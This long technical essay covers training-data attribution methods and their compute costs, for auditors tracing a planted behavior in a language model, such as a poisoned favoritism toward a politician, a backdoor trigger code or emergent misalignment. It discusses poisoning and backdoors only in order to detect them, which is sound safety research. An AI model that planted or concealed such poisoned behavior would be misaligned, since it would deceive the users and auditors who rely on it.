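In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ran one of the larger searches of this kind to find which pretraining texts help a model to reason. They had the real pretraining data for two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, but could not feasibly search all of it. They sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens in total, and went through the sample once.

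Ruis and colleagues fitted the curvature on 100,000 documents, which by the formula takes about 4% as much arithmetic as the candidate pass. But the fit needs a lot of memory, with about 70 billion curvature values for the smaller model and 320 billion for the larger one, or nine to ten per parameter. Ruis and colleagues still name the document gradients as the bottleneck.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Usable XAI* because they scored only 100 candidates per query. They ran Llama 2 13B on eight A100s, NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs) common in university clusters. Fitting the curvature took 3 hours and 11 minutes, and scoring the 100 candidates took about 3 minutes. At that speed, scoring would take longer than the fit once there were more than around 6,000 candidates, which is still a very small search.

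Skipping the curvature would avoid the fit but make the ranking worse. In one test, Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, then repeated the fine-tuning without the 2,000 examples that a method ranked most influential. Accuracy fell to 0.38 with EK-FAC's ranking, to 0.43 with a plain dot product of gradients, and to 0.57 when they removed examples at random. With 1,000 examples removed, EK-FAC and the dot product performed equally well. Since the fit is a small part of any large search, it is usually worth doing.

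### Searching fewer texts, or asking more questions at once

The easiest way to reduce computation is to score only texts that share words with the query. Grosse and colleagues did this with TF-IDF, a keyword score that gives rare words more weight, and kept the top 10,000 texts for each query. On their 52-billion-parameter model, scoring those texts takes a thousandth of the computation needed to score 10 million.

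The keyword filter discards texts that share the query's theme but not its wording, and those were the most interesting results for the largest model. An auditor who already knows a backdoor's trigger would lose little, but the filter could remove the evidence of a secret loyalty before the search begins.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured how far keyword matches differ from influential texts. They prompted an 8-billion-parameter model for thousands of facts and retrieved ten training texts for each. To test whether a text influenced the model, they trained the finished model on it for one more step and measured the change in the answer's probability, which they call a tail-patch score.

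Texts chosen by BM25, a standard keyword ranking, scored 0.83% on average, compared with 2.11% for texts chosen by the gradient method. But BM25 was better at finding texts that stated the fact, with at least one in the top ten for 85% of the facts, compared with 52% for the gradient method. A keyword filter that keeps 10,000 texts and then scores them by influence would lose less than keyword ranking alone.

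Query batching avoids the filter's bias. The software holds the gradients of many queries in memory, each multiplied by the inverse curvature, and compares every candidate with all of them before discarding it. Full query gradients would not fit in memory, so Grosse and colleagues compress each layer's gradient into a product of two thin matrices of rank 32. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, this replaces about 67 million numbers with about 655,000. They found that the compression barely changed the scores and let them hold hundreds of queries at once. Ruis and colleagues used the same approach for about 80 queries per model.

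The drawback is that the auditor has to choose every query before the pass begins, and auditors seldom know all their queries in advance. After seeing which texts rank highest for one conversation about the politician, the auditor will want to try a second conversation, which requires another pass.

### Storing compressed gradients

If the gradients were small enough to store, later queries would be cheap. Random projection shrinks them by multiplying each one by the same random matrix $R$, which has $k$ rows and one column for every parameter:

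$$\tilde g = R\,g, \qquad k \ll P.$$

The dot product of two shortened gradients is close to that of the originals if $k$ is large enough. The curvature matrix also shrinks, to $k \times k$. The auditor makes one pass over the candidates and saves the results as an index. Each new query then needs only one gradient and a comparison with the index.

The random matrix itself can be very large. According to *TRAK* (2023), which introduced a well-known method of this type, a matrix for a model with 300 million parameters and $k = 1{,}024$ would take more than a terabyte (TB). TRAK's software generates the matrix in blocks to avoid storing it, but projection remains one of the method's most compute-intensive steps. Choe and colleagues could not run TRAK on models with billions of parameters because it ran out of memory even on 80 GB GPUs.

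LoGRA uses the same layer structure as K-FAC. It shortens a layer's inputs and output gradients separately, with two small random matrices, and then multiplies the results, so it never holds the full gradient in memory. For an 8-billion-parameter model with gradients shortened to about 4,000 dimensions, the random matrices take about 1 GB, compared with 128 TB for a single large matrix.

Choe and colleagues compared LoGRA with EK-FAC on Llama 3 8B, using 256 queries and a billion tokens of web text. They estimated that EK-FAC would need 11,300 A100-hours, because only four queries fitted in memory at a time and it would therefore take 64 passes over the text, at about 177 hours each. They did not use rank-32 compression, which would have greatly reduced the number of passes. At the speeds they report for LoGRA, building the index would take about 59 hours on one A100, and scoring all 256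 queries would take less than two hours.

LoGRA's reported speed-up of up to 6,500 times excludes the pass that builds the index. With that pass included, LoGRA is about 185 times faster for this set of queries, and the advantage grows with each additional set.

The index for that billion tokens took 3.5 TB, and Choe and colleagues say that storage, not compute, kept them from using more text. At the same rate, an index for 15 trillion tokens, the size they give for Llama 3's pretraining corpus, would take about 52,000 TB.

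Chang and colleagues did index an entire pretraining corpus of web pages, with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. Their method, TrackStar, rescales each parameter's gradient by its typical size, applies a two-sided projection like LoGRA's, and corrects for curvature. It then scales every gradient to length one. The index occupies 87 TB. They had trained the model on two passes over the corpus, so by the $6PT$ rule, building the index took about half as much computation as training. Few outsiders could build such an index, even with the developer's data.

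Scaling the gradients to length one was essential. Without it, long and irrelevant passages ranked highest merely because their gradients were large. Because of this scaling, however, a TrackStar score can rank texts but no longer estimates how much a text changed the response.

Projection loses information, and the loss may not show in small tests. Chang and colleagues scored each method on how close to the top it ranked a sentence stating the queried fact, where 1 means always first. TRAK scored 0.401 when each query had only 300 distractors, but 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences. They blame the drop mostly on the output that TRAK differentiates and on its lack of length scaling, so better design fixes part of it.

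The rest depends on the size of the projection. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that, under its assumptions, projecting from $d$ dimensions down to $k$ can shrink the scores of influential examples by a factor of order $k/d$, while the bound on the scores of unrelated examples shrinks only by $\sqrt{k/d}$. If $k$ is a ten-thousandth of $d$, the signal could fall 10,000-fold and the noise only 100-fold. If the projection is too small, TRAK may therefore be unable to distinguish influential examples from unrelated ones. In practice, Chang and colleagues stopped at 65,536 dimensions because of memory, although the results for their 8-billion-parameter model were still improving.

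### What LoRIF saves, and what it gives up

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses the index further to make room for a larger projection. After a two-sided projection, a text's gradient for one layer is a matrix, which LoRIF approximates as the product of one column and one row. For a layer of GPT-2 small with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, projected to a quarter of its size on each side, LoRIF stores 960 numbers instead of 147,456. It also records curvature only in the directions where the curvature is largest, and uses the damping alone in the other directions.

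This is a coarse approximation. In GPT-2 small and Olmo 3 7B, a single column and row capture only 30% to 39% of the gradient's squared size. Even so, Li and colleagues found that, for the same amount of storage, using a larger projection improved the scores more than keeping additional columns and rows.

The methods were compared on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), with about 233,000 training texts and 487 queries. Accuracy was tested by retraining the model on 100 random halves of the data, as Wang and colleagues did for ASTRA.

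| Method | Rank correlation with retraining | Storage | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2.1 GiB (curvature only) | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, large index | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| TrackStar | 0.26 | 575 GiB | 241 seconds |
| LoRIF, small index | 0.21 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |
| Dot product of projected gradients | 0.06 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
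| Similarity of internal representations | 0.01 | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 seconds |

A GiB is about 7% larger than a GB. EK-FAC took 7 hours to fit. Building the large LoRIF index took 6 hours, and building LoGRA's took 37 minutes.

EK-FAC predicted the results of retraining best, but Li and colleagues came very close to it with a variant that the table leaves out. When they stored the projected gradients without the column-and-row compression, the correlation rose to 0.388 and the queries took 26 minutes. The index took up 2,298 GiB, far more than the model's weights. Stored gradients can apparently match EK-FAC if the auditor has enough disk space.

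The 20 hours also show that the $6PT$ rule gives only a minimum. One pass over this dataset takes about $9 \times 10^{16}$ operations, or minutes of arithmetic on the H200, the newer NVIDIA GPU used for this work. Repeated passes and moving data in and out of memory can take far longer.

Li and colleagues indexed fine-tuning data for larger models. Preprocessing took 68 to 72 hours on one H200 for Olmo 3 7B, with 2.2 million examples, and 186 to 200 hours on two H200s for Apertus-70B, with 3.8 million. The Apertus index occupied 334 GiB in the smaller version and 1,335 GiB in the larger one. After indexing, a batch of 1,000 queries took 4 to 14 minutes.

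Retraining these models many times would have taken too much compute, so Li and colleagues used tail-patch scores instead. On Apertus, LoRIF scored 0.26% with the small index and 0.39% with the large one, compared with 0.18% for LoGRA, whose index was larger than both of LoRIF's. They also had a language model rate the top text for each query from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (nearly identical). On Apertus, LoRIF averaged 2.9 and LoGRA 2.2. An auditor can therefore expect many top-ranked texts to be only loosely related to the query.

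This makes a thorough search practical for anyone who has a fine-tuning dataset. At \$4 per GPU-hour, the larger Apertus index would cost about \$1,600 to build, and the smaller one fits on a laptop. But LoRIF still needs a gradient for every text, and Li and colleagues have not tested it at pretraining scale. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens is about 7,700 times the size of their Apertus dataset. If compute and storage grew in proportion, even the smaller index would take about 2.9 million GPU-hours and 2,800 TB.

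### Small proxy models and faster software

Auditors can also save compute by calculating the gradients on a smaller model than the one under audit. A proxy with a tenth of the parameters cuts the computation by about 90%. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) supports this approach by arguing that data influences models consistently across scale. But the top-ranked texts for the shutdown query differed in kind between Grosse and colleagues' smallest and largest models, which is evidence against relying on a proxy for subtle behavior.

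*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) scores texts with a small network instead of gradients. It computes gradient similarities for a sample of texts, then trains a network of 68 million parameters to reproduce the resulting rankings from the text alone. This network scored candidates 35 times faster than LoGRA run on the 4-billion-parameter target model, and 18 times faster than LoGRA run on a 1.7-billion-parameter proxy.

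In one test, Influcoder was used to find 66 toxic examples hidden among 10,000 ordinary ones. It did nearly as well as a gradient method, scoring 0.646 against 0.659, and took about 6 minutes including setup, compared with 80 minutes for the gradient method.

Influcoder's accuracy drops sharply on kinds of text missing from its training sample. This is a serious weakness for an auditor without the corpus, who would have to train the small network on public text, which may look quite different from planted examples. Influcoder also leaves out the curvature. It seems best suited to a first pass over a very large pool, followed by a proper influence calculation on the examples that rank near the top.

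Better software reduces the compute and storage needed without further approximation. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that can hold a layer's gradient either as a full matrix or as the layer's inputs and the gradients of its outputs, from which the matrix can be computed. For a text of 512 tokens and a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the second form takes about 10 million numbers instead of 67 million. For the same layer, the full matrix is smaller when the text is longer than about 3,300 tokens. The library estimates the resources each form needs and uses the one that needs fewer.

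On average, dattri-LLM ran 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library. Liu and colleagues used it to run EK-FAC on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four H200 GPUs, although they scored only 512 texts per run and used projection to shrink the gradients. A threefold speedup helps an auditor with a fixed budget, but it does not make scoring a whole pretraining corpus feasible.

### The price of a 10-million-text scan

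Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or 5.12 billion tokens, for most of their results. On the 52-billion-parameter model, one pass takes about

$$6 \times (52 \times 10^9) \times (5.12 \times 10^9) \approx 1.6 \times 10^{21}$$

operations. An A100 can in theory perform 312 trillion operations per second, but Choe and colleagues' EK-FAC timings imply that it managed about 75 trillion. At that speed the scan takes about 5,900 A100-hours. They give a cloud price of about \$4 per A100-hour in 2024, which makes the total about \$24,000.

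Indexing costs much less with newer hardware and methods. Based on Li and colleagues' times for Apertus, two H200s with LoRIF could index the same 10 million texts in about 730 GPU-hours, or \$2,900 if an H200 also costs \$4 per hour. This estimate is probably low, since some of their texts must have been shorter than 512 tokens. The dollar totals are proportional to rental prices, which vary between providers and change often.

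Suppose that the auditor did have the corpus, that it contained 15 trillion tokens, and that 250 short documents in it planted the politician. The scan covers

$$\frac{5.12 \times 10^9}{15 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.034\%$$

of the corpus. A random sample of that size would contain 0.085 planted documents on average, and the chance of catching even one is about 8%. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need to scan about 1.2% of the corpus, or 180 billion tokens. That is 35 times as much text, and at the A100 price it would cost about \$820,000. The influence score would still have to pick the planted document out of some 350 million others.

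Sampling works better for behavior that a model learned from many texts. Ruis and colleagues found that a document that influenced a model's answer to one arithmetic question tended to influence its answers to others of the same type, so a random sample was likely to contain useful examples. For factual questions, whether the sample included the most influential documents depended more on chance. The same is probably true for a planted behavior that a model learned from a few hundred documents.

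The odds are much better if the behavior came from fine-tuning. A dataset of 3.8 million examples is small enough to score in full, without sampling. But the auditor has to obtain that dataset first, and more compute doesn't help with that.

### What different budgets buy

The sums in this table are illustrative, and they assume \$4 per GPU-hour.

| Auditor | Budget | What it could pay for |
|---|---|---|
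| Individual | \$1,000 | EK-FAC on an 8-billion-parameter model, with about 2 million candidate texts and a few queries |
| University group | \$50,000 | A reusable index of millions of fine-tuning examples for a 70-billion-parameter model, or an EK-FAC scan of 10 million texts on a 52-billion-parameter model |
| State institute | \$10 million or more | An index of most or all of one 70-billion-parameter model's pretraining corpus, if the developer supplies it |

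An individual can do more than the compute needed for a full search suggests. Choe and colleagues ran EK-FAC for an 8-billion-parameter model on a single A100, and keyword filtering would allow many more queries with the same compute. The university group gets the most from its resources, because it can reuse an index of fine-tuning data for as many queries as it wants. The state institute has to repeat its pretraining-scale indexing for every new model. An institute with several models to audit would probably do better to index the fine-tuning data of each than the pretraining corpus of one.

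Open models with trillions of parameters present a different difficulty, which is fitting them in memory. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for any one token, so a scan takes about twice as many operations as on a 52-billion-parameter model. But all 2.8 trillion have to be in memory. At two bytes each, they take 5.6 TB, which fills 40 H200s and leaves no room for gradients. Renting those 40 would cost about \$160 per hour at the same rate, so a university group could afford a few days.

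The curvature is harder to handle, because EK-FAC needs nine or ten values per parameter, which would take more than 50 TB for Kimi K3. The software could keep most of that on disk and load one layer at a time, or shrink it by projection as Liu and colleagues did. Each token also passes through less than 4% of the parameters, so estimating the curvature for all of them would probably take far more text than Ruis and colleagues used. The largest model in any of these studies has 110 billion parameters. The first attempt at attribution on a model the size of Kimi K3 would probably cost more in engineering than in GPU time.

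## What an influence score means when the real training data is missing

An auditor without the training data can still score substitute data, which is public or generated text that stands in for it. Such a score measures sensitivity, meaning how the finished model would respond to further training on a text, whether or not it has already trained on that text. It does not measure provenance, meaning which training examples caused a behavior. Sensitivity can suggest what kind of text to look for, but it cannot show that a text was in the training data. The score is also less reliable when the auditor has to estimate the curvature of the loss from data the model wasn't trained on.

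### Whether attribution needs the corpus

One can argue that influence scores are meaningless when the training data is missing. Attribution ranks the examples a model trained on, and the auditor doesn't have them. The auditor can only rank other texts, which may have had no part in training.

Shiyuan Zhang and colleagues take roughly this view in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*. They define an attribution method as a function that takes a query, a training set and a model, and returns a score for each training example. They study five situations in which an outsider has the full training set but lacks the trained model, the details of its design, or the computing power to train it. They exclude missing data because it would break the definition of the task more severely than a missing model would, and point to membership inference as the usual approach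 in that case.

Their results show that a missing model is fairly easy to replace. They trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles and checked whether attribution scores predicted the effect of retraining on random subsets. Scores from a model of the same design had a rank correlation of 0.169 with the outcomes, compared with 0.165 for scores from DistilGPT2, which has two-thirds as many parameters. The auditor in the politician example has the exact model but none of the data. Zhang and colleagues expect disclosure laws such as the European Union's AI Act to help. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but a summary contains no texts to score.

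An influence score estimates how the model would change if a text were given a little extra weight in training. The text doesn't need to have been in the training corpus already. Grosse and colleagues call it "inessential" whether the added text matches an existing example. Membership in the corpus matters only if the auditor reads the score as the effect of deleting the text.

Influence scores can be computed even for sentences that were not in the training data. "Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" used such sentences to test how word order affects influence. The test involved an invented country, the Republic of Astrobia, and its first president, Zorald Pfaff. Made-up sentences were scored against a query that completed a sentence about the first president with his name. Sentences that gave the office before the name had consistently high scores. None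 of them was in the training data, so they had contributed nothing to the model. The scores were reasonable estimates of what adding the sentences would do, but it would have been false to read them as a record of what had shaped the model.

An auditor without the training data can't do attribution in its usual sense, but influence scores still provide information about the model.

### Final-model-only attribution

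*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) examines what attribution can measure for someone who has a finished model but cannot rerun its training and has no intermediate checkpoints. Anyone who downloads a weights-only release is in this position. They can't find out what each example contributed during training, but they can measure how sensitive the finished model is to an example.

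As the standard for this, Wei and colleagues propose further training. Starting from the finished parameters $\theta$, they train the model a little more on the full training set $D$, and separately on $D_{-i}$, the same set without example $i$. The sensitivity is the difference between the two results:

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\, g\big(\theta + \Delta\theta(D_{-i}, \xi)\big) - g\big(\theta + \Delta\theta(D, \xi)\big) \Big].$$

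Here $g$ is the loss on the query, $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the parameters, and $\xi$ is the random order of the examples. A positive value means the example supports the response, since the loss is higher without it.

The subtraction is needed because developers usually stop training before the loss stops falling. Suppose the query's loss is 2.0 in the finished model, 1.7 after more training on everything, and 1.8 after more training on everything except one text. The text lowers the loss by 0.1, the difference between 1.8 and 1.7. Comparing 1.8 with 2.0 would wrongly suggest that the model does better without the text, because that drop comes from the additional training.

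Averaging over $\xi$ removes the effect of the random order. Wei and colleagues averaged 100 runs for each example, though 10 or 20 gave most of the benefit. The test takes a lot of compute even for small models. Each run on BERT, an early language model, took about 12 minutes, so testing 50 examples took around 1,000 GPU-hours.

Further training resembles the PBRF but uses the ordinary training loss instead of a special objective. That makes it a harder standard for influence scores to meet, and closer to what an auditor would mean by "more training".

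Wei and colleagues prove that several gradient methods, including influence functions, approximate further training when there is only a little of it. In their experiments on four tabular datasets, plain dot products of gradients often matched further training well at first, but got worse as training continued. Influence functions were more consistent, but never matched further training as well as the dot products did at their best.

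All the methods did much worse on photographs and film-review snippets. Wei and colleagues concede that one could argue the scores there don't resemble further training at all. The reviews were difficult partly because, for each query, all but one or two of the true sensitivities were close to zero.

The scores also had almost no correlation with the results of leave-one-out retraining from scratch on two of the tabular datasets. Wang and colleagues' better results with ASTRA came from removing half the data at once, which gives a much larger signal than removing one example. For a single text, gradient scores appear to measure sensitivity roughly and contribution very poorly.

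Wei and colleagues still assume that the person running the test has the training set, since $D$ appears in both terms of the formula. They note, however, that there is "no obstacle" to further training on new texts. An auditor could replace $D$ with a substitute set $U$ and compare further training with and without a candidate $z$:

$$s(z) = \mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\, g\big(\theta + \Delta\theta(U, \xi)\big) - g\big(\theta + \Delta\theta(U \cup \{z\}, \xi)\big) \Big].$$

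The auditor can compute every term from the downloaded weights and public text. The computation is too slow for millions of candidates but practical for a shortlist of ten or twenty. The weak point is $U$, because if it differs greatly from the corpus, further training will pull the model away from the version the auditor wanted to study. The amount of training should therefore be small.

### Sensitivity without provenance, and the reverse

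The Astrobia sentences show that a model can be sensitive to texts it never saw. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in a more realistic setting, using GPT-2 to compute influence scores for the Wikipedia articles before and after fine-tuning it on them. They then tested both sets of scores against retraining. The scores from before fine-tuning had a rank correlation of 0.182 with the retraining outcomes, compared with 0.161 for the scores from after.

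Predictions were better than chance even when they came from small image classifiers with random parameters, which had learned nothing. These correlations are modest and come from small models, but they show that a sensible-looking ranking does not prove that the model trained on the texts in it.

Wei and colleagues mention that sensitivity may be hard to measure when a model has saturated on an example, meaning it has learned the example so well that more training hardly changes anything. The text that did most to cause a behavior may therefore have a low score.

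Four versions of the politician case show how these differences affect an audit. In each, someone trained the favoritism into the model with synthetic dialogues, and the auditor computes influence scores for several million public texts.

The auditor's best case is a pool that contains a near-copy of a planted dialogue. Some evidence suggests the near-copy would rank high. Grosse and colleagues tested six famous quotations that their models could complete, and the top 100 texts for each contained nearly identical passages. But the scores varied widely. The top text scored 0.452 for the Gettysburg Address and 0.009 for the opening line of *Anna Karenina*.

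Saturation probably explains part of that gap. If a model already gives a response a probability of 0.99, further training can raise its log-probability by only about 0.01. This shrinks every candidate's score by a similar proportion, so the ranking doesn't change. Saturation on a candidate text is more harmful because it shrinks only that candidate's gradient, which could push the planted dialogue below texts that merely resemble it. An auditor should therefore not discard texts for falling below a fixed score.

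Even if a near-copy had the highest influence score, that would not prove that the developer trained on that page. The planted dialogue may have come from a private file with similar wording. The model may also have written the text on the page, if a user posted one of the assistant's answers online, so the auditor should check whether the page is older than the model's release.

If the pool contains nothing like the planted dialogues, some text will still rank first. If the scores of 10 million irrelevant texts were random draws from a bell curve, the highest would typically be more than five standard deviations above the average. Real scores are more uneven. On Grosse and colleagues' 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of texts accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. A large gap between the top text and the rest is therefore weak evidence that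 the auditor has found the cause.

The text with the highest influence score may have little to do with the query. Wei and colleagues ranked film-review snippets by how much they affected each prediction, and the same two ranked highest almost every time: "a fresh infusion" and "outnumber the hits by three-to-one". They concluded that these snippets mattered for judging sentiment in general. Grosse and colleagues found that one of the top texts for a query about making paperclips was the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times. It scored 0.910 on their smallest model, higher than the Gettysburg text scored on their largest.

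An easy safeguard is to score the same pool against unrelated queries, such as requests for recipes or help with spelling. The auditor can't learn anything about the politician from texts that rank near the top for every query.

A balanced newspaper report on the election that didn't cause the model's behavior may still score high because it shares names and vocabulary with the query. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) tested directly for this confusion by training pairs of small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. One model in each pair saw the full data, and the other saw the same data with all examples of a certain grammatical pattern or fact removed. The researchers could then confirm that the first model had learned the pattern or fact from the removed texts, and check whether influence scores identified those texts.

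On average, the high-scoring texts were relevant to the query, but many did not contain the property itself. Their number and the way they were relevant depended on the property, the size of the model and the scoring method. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a larger search by Ruis and colleagues, in which documents supporting the correct fact were among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. According to *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), this gap between influential texts and texts that state the fact narrows as models grow. The gap may therefore be smaller in frontier models than in these small ones, but a theme such as favoritism is also harder to identify than a fact.

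Sindlinger and colleagues reduced the confusion by scoring each text against a correct sentence and a nearly identical incorrect one, then ranking the texts by the difference. The auditor could do the same with the saved exchange and a copy that praises a rival instead. A balanced report should score about the same against both versions and drop in the ranking, while a dialogue that praises only the man praised in the saved exchange should stay near the top.

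Another check is to train a clean model on the top-ranked texts and see whether the behavior appears. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as subtly harmful medical advice, also misbehaves in unrelated areas. They studied four weights-only models and ranked a million documents from an open web corpus by how strongly each document activated internal features linked to the misbehavior. This is a similarity method, not an influence function. The top-ranked documents were stories about villains and domination.

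Fine-tuning on the documents did not reliably produce the misbehavior, even though they looked like a plausible cause. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same content did reliably produce it. The form of the text mattered as well as its subject, so an auditor who only read the top-ranked documents would have been too confident that they were the cause.

Suppose the favoritism appears only when the prompt contains a random-looking code that is found in no public text. The planted examples taught the model to associate the code with the favoritism. Public texts can still score well by matching the response, but they would point to where the model learned to praise politicians, not to how the code came to trigger it.

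In the Astrobia test, scores fell to nearly zero when Grosse and colleagues removed the name Zorald Pfaff from their sentences. That name was part of the response rather than the prompt, so the test is not an exact parallel. But it shows that a text on the right subject can score almost nothing without the right words, so low scores across a public pool are not evidence that a model is clean.

An auditor who has captured the code in a saved exchange can easily write dialogues that contain it and score them. They would probably score high, but so did the sentences about Zorald Pfaff, a name there was no reason to expect in the model's training data. The auditor could interpret the scores only by comparing them with others, such as scores for the same dialogues with a different random code, or scores for the original dialogues on a related model that nobody suspects.

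### Curvature from the wrong data

All four cases assume that the auditor has the right curvature, which also depends on the corpus. The two-parameter example shows how much an error in the curvature could matter. The query gradient was $(1, 1)$, the candidates had gradients $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the curvature was 4 along the first parameter and 1 along the second. The scores were 0.5 and 1, so the second candidate ranked higher.

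Suppose that the real data was mostly assistant dialogues, which constrained the first parameter, but the auditor estimates the curvature from web pages, which mostly constrain the second. The auditor then gets curvatures of 1 and 4 instead of 4 and 1. The first candidate now scores $2/1 = 2$ and the second scores $1/4 = 0.25$, which reverses the ranking and puts the wrong candidate ahead by a factor of eight. The bad estimate is worse here than ignoring curvature, which would have put the wrong candidate ahead by only a factor of two.

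The sample doesn't have to be entirely wrong for this to happen. If a fraction $w$ of it comes from the wrong source, the estimated curvature is $4 - 3w$ along the first parameter and $1 + 3w$ along the second. The two candidates tie when

$$\frac{2}{4 - 3w} = \frac{1}{1 + 3w}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad w = \frac{2}{9}.$$

In this example, the ranking reverses once 22% of the sample comes from the wrong source.

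Heavy damping makes the two estimates agree, but not on the right answer:

| Curvature estimated from | Damping | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right data | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| The wrong data | 0 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| The right data | 10 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| The wrong data | 10 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

At a damping of 10, both estimates put the first candidate ahead. Agreement between two heavily damped rankings is therefore not much reassurance.

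There is only indirect evidence of how often this happens in real models. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) compared several curvature approximations on small networks that classify handwritten digits, and found that more accurate curvature consistently gave better influence scores. Most of the error came from K-FAC's estimates of the curvature in each direction, which also went wrong in the two-parameter example. However, these experiments all used the right data. Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from correcting those estimates in language models.

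For TrackStar, Chang and colleagues deliberately computed part of the curvature from the queries instead of the training texts, to reduce the weight of whatever all the queries had in common, such as their format. This worked slightly better than using the training texts alone. They call the choice of what to play down "somewhat subjective" and say that any set of examples could define it.

That result is mildly reassuring because changing the data made only a small difference. The choice of data still partly determines which resemblances count. An auditor might therefore estimate the curvature from ordinary election coverage, which could lower the scores of texts that share only the topic.

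*A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) addresses the same problem in unlearning, which means removing the effect of particular examples from a trained model. Because the original data is gone, the method estimates the curvature from surrogate data. To keep its guarantee, it adds random noise to the parameters, and the amount depends partly on how far the surrogate data is from the original. Influence scores should include a similar allowance for error, but an auditor without the corpus can only guess at that distance.

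None of these experiments estimates a large language model's curvature from the wrong source and then checks the scores against retraining. Until someone does that, it is sensible to repeat the ranking with curvature estimated from several samples, such as web pages, assistant dialogues and code, and to trust only the texts that stay near the top in all of them. This takes little extra computation, because query batching lets all the versions share one pass over the candidates. This check still can't detect an error that all the samples share.

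### What an auditor can write in a report

Readers of an audit will tend to take "most influential text" to mean "source". Wei and colleagues warn that wider access to these methods might lead people, especially non-experts, to misread the scores or trust them too much. The audit's wording therefore matters, particularly when it names a publisher or developer.

| Result | The report may say | The report may not say |
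|---|---|---|
| One substitute text ranks first | "Of the texts we scored, this one had the highest estimated effect on the response" | "The model learned the response from this text" |
| A public page closely matches the response | "The model is sensitive to text like this, and we don't know whether it trained on this page" | "The developer trained on this page" |
| The top texts share a theme | "Texts of this kind may have shaped the behavior" | "This website is the source of the bias" |
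| No text scores high | "We found no strong candidate among these texts" | "Nobody planted anything in this model" |

Vetter and colleagues set a good example for the third row. They describe their web corpus as a proxy for undisclosed data and report finding recurring narratives in it, but they don't claim that the four models had trained on those documents.

If fine-tuning a clean model on the top-ranked texts reproduces the favoritism, the auditor can also report that such texts can cause it. That would be a serious finding and might justify asking the developer for the training data. But many different texts could have the same effect, so the finding would not show which ones the developer used, or that anyone used them on purpose.

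The auditor should also choose the method before seeing the results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want, despite negative results from others. The auditor has even more freedom than usual here, because they choose the pool of texts, the curvature sample and the damping. A report should list these three choices and every method the auditor tried, including any that failed to rank the suspicious texts near the top.

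## Estimating the missing data from weights and public text

An auditor without the training data can still learn something about it from the weights, especially if the base model is public. Subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned weights gives the total change from fine-tuning. Researchers have used that change to pick useful substitute texts from public collections, estimate how much of the data came from each source, and name some of its topics. An auditor can also test whether the model trained on a particular document. These methods work much better for material that makes up a large share of the data than for a few hundred planted examples.

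### How SELECT chooses public texts

Let $\theta_0$ be the base weights and $\theta_f$ the fine-tuned weights. Under plain gradient descent, the difference between them is the sum of the steps taken on each batch of texts $B_t$:

$$\theta_f - \theta_0 = -\sum_t \eta_t \, \nabla_\theta L(B_t, \theta_t).$$

The auditor knows the left side but none of the batches on the right. Many different sets of texts could add up to nearly the same total, so the auditor can't solve for the real ones. But the auditor can look for public texts that would have moved the base model's weights in the same direction.

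*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces SELECT, a method based on this idea. It is meant to find texts that work as well for fine-tuning as the real data, which is easier than finding the real data.

After subtracting the weights, SELECT has the fine-tuned model label the public texts. If the model sorts news articles by topic, for example, SELECT runs it on thousands of Wikipedia passages and records the topic the model assigns to each. Most of the passages have little to do with the task, and the later steps should discard them.

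SELECT then computes a gradient for every labeled text, using only the model's last layer because this takes much less computation than a full gradient. It reduces each gradient to 4,096 numbers by random projection. Because a text's gradient can point in a different direction later in training and the real intermediate checkpoints are missing, SELECT also computes gradients at artificial checkpoints, which are weighted averages of the base and fine-tuned weights.

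The last step is to choose the texts. Picking those that individually best match the weight difference tends to produce many near-copies of the same text. Suppose the weight difference points along $(1, 1)$. Two near-identical texts would each push the parameters by $(4, 1)$, and a third would push them by $(0, 3)$. Their dot products with the weight difference are 5, 5 and 3, so the two similar texts rank first. Together, however, they push along $(8, 2)$, which is well off the target, while one of them and the third text push along $(4, 4)$, which is exactly right. SELECT adds texts one at a time, each time taking the one that brings the running total closest to the direction of the weight difference. (The objective printed in the paper sums plain dot products, which would pick the two similar texts, so the software presumably compares directions.)

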